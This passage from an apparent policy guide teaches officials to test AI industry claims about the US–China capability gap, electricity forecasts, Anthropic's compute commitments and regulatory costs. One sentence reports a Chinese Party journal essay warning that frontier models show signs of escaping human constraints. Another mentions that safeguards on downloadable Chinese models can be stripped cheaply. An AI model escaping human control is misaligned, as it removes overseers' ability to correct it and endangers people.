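where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), work out to e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI found the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

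It then converted ability into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5). If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, which is why the two look alike on easy tests.

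CAISI got the eight-month figure by finding the American model that had performed about as well as V4 Pro. That was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted a line through each country's best models over time, and the two lines were roughly eight months apart. The best American models had therefore taken about eight months to gain 460 points, or 58 points a month. If they had improved twice as fast, the same difference in ability would have been a gap of four months. The figure is the age of the American model that V4 Pro matched, and it does not predict when DeepSeek will match GPT-5.5.

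### Objections to the eight months

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then two months old. DeepSeek may have reported its scores accurately. CAISI reproduced the company's score on one public science test to make sure it was running the model properly. The disagreement is about which tests to count, and a company that picks its tests after seeing the results, whether Chinese or American, will tend to pick flattering ones.

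CAISI's method has weaknesses too. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and when CAISI released the result, it had promised a full description but not published one. The five fields carry equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted for about a fifth of V4 Pro's score. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2 out of its next major assessment and added a new cyber test, so the two results are not strictly comparable. A single ability score also hides that V4 Pro was nearly level in mathematics and far behind in cyber.

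The best answer to the objection about private tests is a second tester with its own private tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has for cyber. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that V4 Pro performed about as well on short tasks as an American model released five months earlier. On a long simulated attack, V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier. These results cover only one field, but they make it unlikely that CAISI's finding is an artefact of its own tests.

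CAISI also belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. It sits in the Commerce Department, which administers the controls on chip exports. It announced its first DeepSeek results in 2025 under the NIST headline *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI (2025) also measured how often another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with Communist Party talking points (about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English). It is unclear whether this interest would lead CAISI to overstate or understate the gap. A large gap suggests that American policy is working, and a small one helps to justify tighter controls or a bigger budget. However, CAISI has published findings that favour DeepSeek. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

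### Other measurements, and Kimi K3

Some public rankings show almost no gap. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, a figure that Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) repeated. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of around 3%, down from about 9% in May.

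A percentage gap in scores like these can mean very little, because the zero point of an ability scale is arbitrary. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro's 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 20% without changing any of the predicted success rates. An official who hears that China is 3% behind should ask which scale the figure uses and what a 3% difference would mean for a task that matters.

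On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the lead "gone". It cited public leaderboards run by the evaluator Arena, where Kimi K3 beat the newest American models at front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that users see. The article then turned immediately to the regulation debate, warning that tougher safety rules could slow American companies.

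scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a detailed post on Substack, showed how far the answer depends on the index. Moonshot had published 35 benchmark results. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, but the 35 included no cyber tests and little serious mathematics. On an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives most of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, the gap was about a month and a half. On an index by the research group Epoch AI, which takes account of how difficult each test is, it was between four and a half and five and a half months, rounding scaling01's figures up slightly. The two indexes even pointed in opposite directions. Extending the trends put Chinese models ahead in late 2027 on the first and never on the second.

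Government testers examined only Kimi K3's cyber skills. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so on about 20.

| Measured by | Tests | Chinese model | Gap |
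|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as CAISI read its results | DeepSeek's own choice | V4 Pro | 2 months |
| CAISI, May | Nine tests in five fields | V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) | Nine tests in four fields | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI, July | Cyber only | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Mostly agents and short coding tasks | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
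| scaling01, Epoch AI index | Many tests, adjusted for difficulty | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Converting a score gap to months adds uncertainty. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January, and by 8 points on its index. It also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months, but the frontier had probably been moving faster than that average. Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag from 2023 to about the end of 2025 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

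In July, Tarun Chhabra claimed a lead of six to nine months. Six months fits the broad tests, but nine looks high for Kimi K3. He may have been counting models that Anthropic had not released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, six weeks before the company announced it. A developer that counts such models can truthfully report a longer lead than outsiders can measure. An aide should ask Chhabra which models and tests he meant.

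More recent estimates conflict. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee that November, concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example was a model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) that an American developer judged comparable to Mythos Preview at building cyber exploits, five months after Anthropic held Mythos Preview back as too dangerous. A gap of five months instead of six is a modest change, and the comparison came from a competitor of Zhipu. The committees' better argument is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A week later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and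 a crackdown on distillation.

### Whether China's government has the same goal

American lobbyists often describe the race with China as a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the research behind Transformer's article, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and a co-author named Liu traced how companies have used the race as an argument since 2017. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules.

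The researchers argue that China's own plans do not describe a race to AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is about getting AI into industry and public services. On AGI, the five-year plan of March 2026 calls only for China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that Party leaders see AI as a tool for their economic, political and social goals. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, similarly told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI.

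Published plans are weak evidence by themselves, because a government could be racing in secret. Spending is harder to fake. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But low spending could mean either that a government does not want AGI or that it wants AGI and cannot get the chips or the money. Chan gives both as reasons for China's approach.

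How China uses its chips is stronger evidence of whether it is racing to AGI. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably pool its scarce computing power in one or two projects, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. China does have a crash programme to make its own chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, but it would need those chips for factories and phones as well as for AGI.

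The researchers' case needs two qualifications. Leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI, so Chinese companies may be racing even if their government isn't. Official language has also changed since the AI+ plan. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, so it is no longer accurate to say that official Chinese sources ignore superintelligence. Such concerns could make Beijing more cautious, although American developers have issued similar warnings and kept building.

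The House committees are the clearest example of people who think the race is real, but they describe a race for customers. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", along with state investment funds and subsidised computing power. They describe America as racing to build superintelligence and China as copying American models to close the gap. David Sacks has similarly defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. The competition for customers is well documented, but it supports building an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, which is the committees' first recommendation. A company that wants relief from safety rules would have to explain how that relief would help.

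Funding matters on this side too, because advocates of safety rules gain if legislators stop worrying about the race. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that supports work on AI safety. The article discloses this funding and reports that the foundation also funded two of the think tanks that shaped the case for chip controls, so its money has gone to both sides of the argument about China.

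### The "AGI Manhattan Project" of 2017

According to the *New Yorker*, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer's retelling of the story includes no response from Altman and does not describe what the official did to check the claim.

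That leaves the verdict of one unnamed official, which is mostly about Altman's motive, and a sales pitch can still be true. The public record provides some help. In 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, which American officials could read. But it covered AI in general, and a national industrial plan is very different from a crash programme to build AGI.

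Officials who hear such a claim today can ask for the name of the organisation running the project, its budget, where its computers are and how the speaker knows. They can also look for signs of secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the original Manhattan Project existed because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Chan notes that Chinese AI laboratories, by contrast, publish detailed technical reports and release their models' weights. This is evidence against a secret programme at the best-known companies, though one could exist elsewhere.

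### Whether the rule would change the gap

In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". For that to happen, the bill would have to slow American developers more than Chinese ones, and the difference would have to be significant compared with the gap of several months between them.

Rules can slow a developer in two ways, and they have different effects. Suppose a rule makes every American developer spend an extra month on testing before each release. A gap of eight months would shrink to seven and stay there. Now suppose a rule slows the research itself by 10% while Chinese research continues at the same pace. The gap would shrink by about 1.2 months every year, and China would catch up in under seven years. A company that predicts defeat is claiming the second effect, so the aide should ask which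 part of the bill slows research. (What compliance costs in money is a separate question.)

Both examples assume that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, which is doubtful. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's o1 showed that a new kind of reasoning model worked. If Chinese developers learn from American releases, delaying a release delays them too. By Chhabra's own account, distillation shortened the American lead by six to nine months, which implies that copying affects the lead more than a month of testing does. Chan, however, told the committee that distillation does not fully explain China's progress.

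Some evidence supports the companies. scaling01 thought that American developers were probably holding back their best models in July 2026 because the law on releasing them was uncertain, and that more thorough safety testing might add another month. If so, legal uncertainty had made the gap between publicly released American and Chinese models look smaller than the real one. The companies could lose customers as a result, but their research would suffer less because their own staff could keep using the models.

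Sheehan argues that China closed much of the gap while regulating AI strictly, which is the best-known argument against the claim that regulation loses the race. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering most chatbots to the public, and their chatbots must follow official limits on political speech. Yet the gap in cyber skills between the best closed models and the best open ones, which are now Chinese, narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026, according to UK AISI. Strict rules and fast progress can therefore go together, so the claim that regulation always loses the race is wrong.

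The argument cannot support much more than that. China might have caught up sooner without its rules, and nobody can observe how fast it would have moved. Chinese developers were also following a path that others had already found, with help from distillation and the state. Most importantly, China's 2023 measures apply to services for the public inside China and exempt research and development that is not offered to the public. They therefore do not show what would happen if a government required tests during development, as some American bills propose.

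California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, offers a closer comparison. A committee can ask each large developer which releases the law has delayed and by how many days. If a developer reports no delays, it should explain why a similar federal rule would be worse.

### What a lead would bring

Even if a rule would shorten the US lead by two months, the importance of that loss depends on what the lead is for, which speakers seldom specify. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, argue that the race metaphor fails because AI has no finish line like the Moon landing that ended the space race. AI capabilities accumulate and spread through published papers, departing staff and copying, so a leader gains only a temporary advantage. They accept that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have stayed out of rivals' reach for decades, but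 those depend on factories and manufacturing experience that are hard to copy.

Their argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. A developer whose models speed up its own research could use a lead of a few months to pull further ahead. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would last, because progress tends to bring diminishing returns and would run into limits on hardware and electricity. They wrote in May 2026, and AI has taken on more of the work of AI research since then, so their doubts deserve less weight now. The claim can be tested, because the gap in months should be growing if self-improvement is giving the leaders a lasting advantage. CAISI's and UK AISI's figures show no sign of that up to July. Scaling01's do, with Anthropic gaining 25 points a year on the Epoch AI index and the fastest Chinese developer gaining 16. Officials can watch scaling01's series to see whether this continues.

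The commercial benefit of a lead is easier to check, and the evidence is mixed. China Daily reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. Developers there apparently care about price as well as quality. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to the cheaper alternative. But Chan notes that closed American models earn far more revenue. A lead therefore seems to be worth money without giving a company control of the market. A company that says otherwise should be able to name the customers it would lose if its lead fell by two months.

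The most concrete benefit of a lead is time for defence. UK AISI treats the gap as a period in which organisations can use the strongest closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses before anyone can get similar abilities without safeguards. By its figures, that period is four to seven months. This is a good reason to value a lead, and also to ask what a company and its customers do with the time. A developer that cites this benefit while opposing a requirement to test its models for cyber risk should explain how defenders would know what to prepare for.

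## Testing a claim about computing power and electricity needs

Developers also point to China when they ask for more electricity. In its 2025 letter calling electricity a "strategic asset", OpenAI urged the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts (GW) of new generating capacity a year, because China had added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. One gigawatt, running all year, supplies about as much electricity as 830,000 American homes use.

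A figure in gigawatts can describe three different things:

- What a developer could use has almost no limit, because more chips always allow more experiments and more customers. "We could use 5 GW" is nearly always true and supports very little.
- What a developer has contracted for is usually much smaller. Anthropic promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for "up to 5GW" of new capacity. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, $100 billion rents an average of about 0.75 GW for ten years. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper, but the 5 GW is a ceiling and only the money is a promise.
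- What a policy goal requires depends on the goal. In July 2025 Anthropic projected that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028 to keep its lead. Someone who wanted a shorter lead, or only enough computing for American customers, would get a smaller number. An aide should ask for the assumptions that connect the goal to the gigawatts.

### From chips to gigawatts

A data centre's power demand depends on the number of chips, the power each chip draws (including its share of the server's power), and the overhead for cooling and other equipment. Engineers express the overhead as a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE). A PUE of 1.2 means the building draws 20% more power than its computers.

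Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, comes in servers of eight that draw up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. For 100,000 chips:

100,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.2 = 153,000 kW = 153 MW

One gigawatt therefore runs about 650,000 H100s. *The Anthropic Trajectory* (2026), an unofficial blog, reports that a site Anthropic rents from SpaceX has more than 222,000 chips and more than 300 MW of power. The formula gives 340 MW for that many chips. Newer chips each draw more power but do far more work per watt, so an aide needs to know the chip model before converting between chips and power.

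The number of chips also determines the training compute:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a long training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips and 49 MW of power. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

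The computing needed to serve users, by contrast, grows with the number of requests and the length of the answers, and it continues for as long as customers use the model. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to research and development, which covers experiments as well as final training runs. A developer that justifies a power request by its number of users may therefore be describing the smaller part of its needs.

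### Turning connection requests into a forecast

A company that wants to build a data centre asks the local utility to connect it to the grid at a stated maximum power. American utilities now hold more than 700 GW of such requests, about ten times what data centres currently use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests*. Demand in Texas for all purposes had never exceeded about 86 GW through 2025. An analyst can get from requests to a forecast in five steps:

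1. Collect the requests, with the site, size and date of each, and separate inquiries from signed contracts.
2. Remove duplicates. A developer that needs 300 MW may apply in three states and build in one. A regional grid operator usually cannot see applications elsewhere, so it should ask applicants to disclose them. If it knows of three applications, it can count each as 100 MW.
3. Apply completion rates taken from past requests in the same region, with separate rates for inquiries and contracts.
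4. Allow for actual use. In 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, reported that data centres on its system drew about half the power they had requested. New sites also take years to fill up.
5. Compare the result with the number of chips that manufacturers can supply and the number of sites, transformers and power plants that builders can finish.

Here is a rough version for the whole country. The figures are real but come from different sources, so the result is only illustrative.

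| Stage | GW | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 700 | Stanciuc's national total |
| After duplicates and abandoned projects | 70 to 140 | One request in five to ten leads to a data centre |
| Power actually drawn | 35 to 98 | 50% to 70% of requested capacity |

The ratio in the second row comes from a former Google senior director quoted in RTO Insider. It already covers abandoned projects, so applying a separate completion rate would discount them twice. The ratio is also one person's estimate, and it is based on the number of requests, not their size. Large projects may be more or less likely to go ahead than small ones.

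Claims about electricity needs can be checked against the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power in May at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, which would need about 31 GW. The 700 GW in requests is about 23 times that, while the estimate of 35 to 98 GW is one to three times it. Reaching 35 to 98 GW is conceivable within several years, but reaching 700 GW would require an enormous expansion of chipmaking, with every new chip going to the United States.

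Adding up companies' announcements can count the same capacity twice, just as adding up grid requests can. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing that developers use from what they own because some developers rent capacity. Anthropic, for example, rents from Google, so adding the two companies' totals would count those chips twice.

### PJM's attempt to screen requests

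PJM runs the electricity grid in Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Each year utilities ask it to raise its demand forecast to account for large new customers. In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, called the latest requests "gargantuan" and warned of billions of dollars in costs. RTO Insider's article criticized PJM for barely reducing the utilities' numbers in its 2025 forecast.

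PJM was stricter the next time. It let only projects with a firm commitment affect the market in which it buys future generating capacity (PJM, 2025). It assumed that a new data centre would take at least 36 months to reach full demand and would use 70% of its capacity unless the utility could justify another figure. It also checked whether its economic model had already counted the same growth.

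The changes made little difference to the forecast. Revisions to large loads lowered the forecast for summer 2026 by 0.7%, according to the American Public Power Association, and Power Magazine reported that the total forecast for summer 2031 fell by 0.8%. PJM still expected the summer peak to grow by 3.6% a year for a decade. Modo Energy, which sells analysis to battery investors, calculated that large loads would add 35.1 GW between 2026 and 2031, while total demand would rise by 34.6 GW. Large loads therefore account for all of the expected net growth, so an error in PJM's data-centre figure would substantially change its growth forecast.

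A small reduction could mean that the utilities' requests were sound or that PJM's screening was weak, and actual demand will help to settle which. Boyd (2026) announced in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that PJM would compare its data-centre forecasts with actual demand every May. But the actual figures come from the same utilities that submit the requests, and a comparison one year ahead is weak evidence of how accurate the 2031 forecast will be. PJM also asks for each customer's latest monthly demand, contract length, minimum payments and exit fees on its new request form (2026), and plans an independent data-centre forecast for 2027 (PJM, 2026).

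In November 2026 PJM's independent market monitor and state ratepayer advocates warned that holding the next capacity auction in December as planned could cost consumers billions unnecessarily. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reported that they wanted PJM to take data centres out of the forecast first.

### Who paid for earlier forecasting errors

American electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year for decades when the 1973 oil crisis began, and utilities expected this to continue. Over the next ten years, demand grew by less than 3% a year. At 7%, demand doubles in a decade, but at 3% it rises by only a third. Utilities cancelled about a hundred planned nuclear reactors.

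The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, started building five reactors and finished one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the unfinished reactors, and bondholders bore much of the loss. Electricity customers in the Pacific Northwest kept paying for the other two. Seattle had commissioned its own study of future electricity demand and, in 1976, declined to buy into the two reactors whose bonds later defaulted.

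Forecasters made another large error around 2000, about computers. In 1999, Mark Mills estimated, in work for a group set up by a coal-supply cooperative, that the internet used about 8% of American electricity. He and Peter Huber wrote in *Forbes* that the digital economy could take half the grid's power within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that Mills had overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold.

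In the same years, independent power companies built far more gas-fired plants than the market needed. Several went bankrupt, including Mirant and NRG in 2003. Much of the loss fell on their shareholders and lenders because these companies, unlike traditional utilities, had no captive customers to charge. Officials can decide who pays if a forecast is wrong, even when they can't judge its accuracy in advance.

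### Deposits and household bills

A connection request is weak evidence that a developer needs the power if making the request costs almost nothing. Under a 2025 Texas law, a large customer pays at least $100,000 for the first study of its request, which is trivial for a data centre costing tens of billions. The utility AEP Ohio adopted stricter rules in 2025, which require new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Its list of requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the missing projects may have been real ones that moved to cheaper places, so the drop does not prove that all 17 GW was speculative.

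More states and utilities are adopting such rules. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reported that public backlash, changing state policies and the way utilities make money were complicating these efforts. Utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so they gain if regulators believe a high forecast. Power producers often gain too, so it is useful evidence when one says that demand is overstated. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quoted James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, as saying that queues "were overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT" because of speculation. His remark is not purely against his interest, though, since he may also have been discouraging competitors from building plants.

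Inflated forecasts can raise bills before anyone builds a data centre. PJM, a US grid operator, pays power plants to be available in future years, and the price depends partly on forecast demand. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26. That increase would add about $22 a month to the bill of a household that accounts for 3 kW of peak demand and whose supplier passes on the full price. Many customers' bills rose by less because their suppliers owned plants or had fixed contracts. PJM's market monitor attributed $23.1 billion, about half the cost of three auctions, to existing and forecast data centres.

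Data centres do not always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024 average electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. This effect is strongest where the grid has spare capacity. The US grid operator PJM had little spare capacity, and its capacity auction for 2027–28 secured about 6.5 GW less than its reliability target.

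### When demand beat the forecasts

Companies reply that they must request power early because building takes years, and that forecasters have also underestimated demand. A good example is Lawrence Berkeley's 2016 projection that American data centres would use about 73 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2020. By 2023 they were using 176 TWh, according to the laboratory's 2024 report, which projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. An earlier federal forecast was too high. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency warned that use could exceed 100 TWh by 2011, but it was still about 70 TWh in 2014. Efficiency gains had held demand down before AI pushed it up.

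*The Anthropic Trajectory* reports that use of Anthropic's programming interface grew about 80-fold in a year, against an internal projection of 10-fold. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that too little computing power could send customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company unable to pay for it (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). Jason Connell, who heads planning at PJM, called the growth rate of electricity demand "higher than anything we have seen in recent decades" even after the stricter screening.

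Underestimating electricity demand is also worse than overestimating it, since a shortage of power can cause blackouts while a surplus only wastes money. This is a good argument for building some spare capacity, but it doesn't show how much to build or why households should pay for it.

### Anthropic's commitments

Contracts are evidence of how much computing a company expects to need, because they commit it to spend money. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that its commitments came to about $895.4 billion, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure", according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). An amendment on 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the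 rest between 2031 and 2045.

An aide can convert the spending into gigawatts. Over four and a quarter years, $451.6 billion comes to about $106 billion a year, which would rent about 8 GW on average at $13 billion per gigawatt per year. This estimate is rough because some of the money buys equipment that will run beyond 2030. But it is consistent with Anthropic's funding announcement in May, which listed agreements for up to 5 GW with Amazon and 5 GW with Google and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). Eight gigawatts is about a sixth of the 50 GW that Anthropic said the whole industry would need by 2028. Other developers could account for the rest, so the two figures do not conflict. A committee should also ask how much of the 8 GW will be in the United States, since capacity abroad does not support a request for American power plants.

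The commitments look cautious compared with recent growth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year (Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). If that growth continued, Anthropic would spend about $102 billion over the next four quarters, well above the $70.7 billion due. Amodei has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can pay its bills if demand is lower than expected.

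Two facts weaken the signal. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of use, while many of its customers can leave at short notice. The contracts therefore show what Anthropic expects, and it could be wrong, as the gas-plant builders were. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors and customers at once. Suppliers who own part of a customer share its risk and may accept larger commitments than a bank would.

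The most persuasive figure in the filing is a smaller one, the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term computing in the third quarter. This computing cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts and helped push the company into an operating loss. A company with enough capacity would not pay that premium, so Anthropic was short of computing, but the cause could have been a lack of chips, buildings or electricity. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, which leaves those three. A request for faster power-plant permits needs evidence that electricity is the obstacle, such as finished buildings waiting for a power connection.

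### Kaplan's claim about training compute

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing used by the company's models had typically been too high. He wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

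This does not contradict Anthropic's requests for more power. By the arithmetic above, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 49 MW for three months, and its $140 million cost is under 2% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. Most of the company's need for power must come from experiments, other training and customers. Better training methods could in principle reduce electricity demand, but Anthropic's spending has risen fourfold a year while its methods improved.

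The claim matters most for the law because some rules depend on how much computation was used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's frontier law cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a model above the threshold, so a strong model below it is exempt even if the same company has trained a larger one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules didn't cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because of the threshold.

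The claim could benefit Anthropic by making it look efficient to new shareholders and by undercutting OpenAI's proposal to pace AI development by a measure taken early in training, which Kaplan's article was written to answer. Opponents of compute-based rules can also quote it. But McCandlish also said that since June Anthropic had recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most because its training is more efficient. A company trying to avoid regulation would have kept quiet and stayed below the threshold. His comparison with rivals is weaker, since he conceded that Anthropic cannot see their figures.

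The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for a smaller Claude model and now thinks about half as many chips trained it, which shows how much outside estimates depend on assumptions. In 2025, Anthropic also corrected Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, telling him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Policymakers could ask whether the company has ever corrected an estimate that was too low.

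A regulator could check the claim with records that already exist. For each model, it would need the type and number of chips and the hours they ran, which Anthropic's cloud suppliers can confirm from their bills. Three details could change the total:

- Operations at 8-bit precision are easier for a chip than 16-bit ones, so the same run can produce different counts.
- Later training, after the model has learned to predict text, can use a great deal of computing. According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic's figure includes it.
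- A small model may learn from the outputs of a larger one. The regulator should ask whether the count includes the computing that trained the larger model.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give several outside organisations access to its internal data. But although METR was free to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic would have less reason to withhold a count of operations, because it is a single number for each model.

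Officials can also compare Kaplan's disclosure with an older forecast. In July 2025 Anthropic projected that developing one frontier model would take a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Running 2 GW of H100s for 90 days would perform about 4 × 10^27 operations, 40 times the threshold that most 2026 Claude models stayed below. The forecast may still come true, since the dates have not arrived and "developing" may include experiments. At the end of 2027, a committee can ask Anthropic how much power its largest model used.

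## Testing a claim that regulation will do harm

Companies that oppose a rule often predict that it will cost billions, delay products or drive businesses away. Regulators need to hear these predictions before they act, and some come true. But a headline number can combine very different kinds of harm.

| Harm | Example for an AI rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct compliance cost | A developer hires auditors and writes reports | Invoices and staff hours, less what it was spending already |
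| Delay | A finished model waits for a test | The dates when the model was ready and when customers got it |
| Lost products or firms | A product never launches in one state, or a start-up closes | Named products and firms, compared with places that have no such rule |
| Wider loss | Other businesses adopt AI more slowly | Economic models, which outsiders can seldom check against events |

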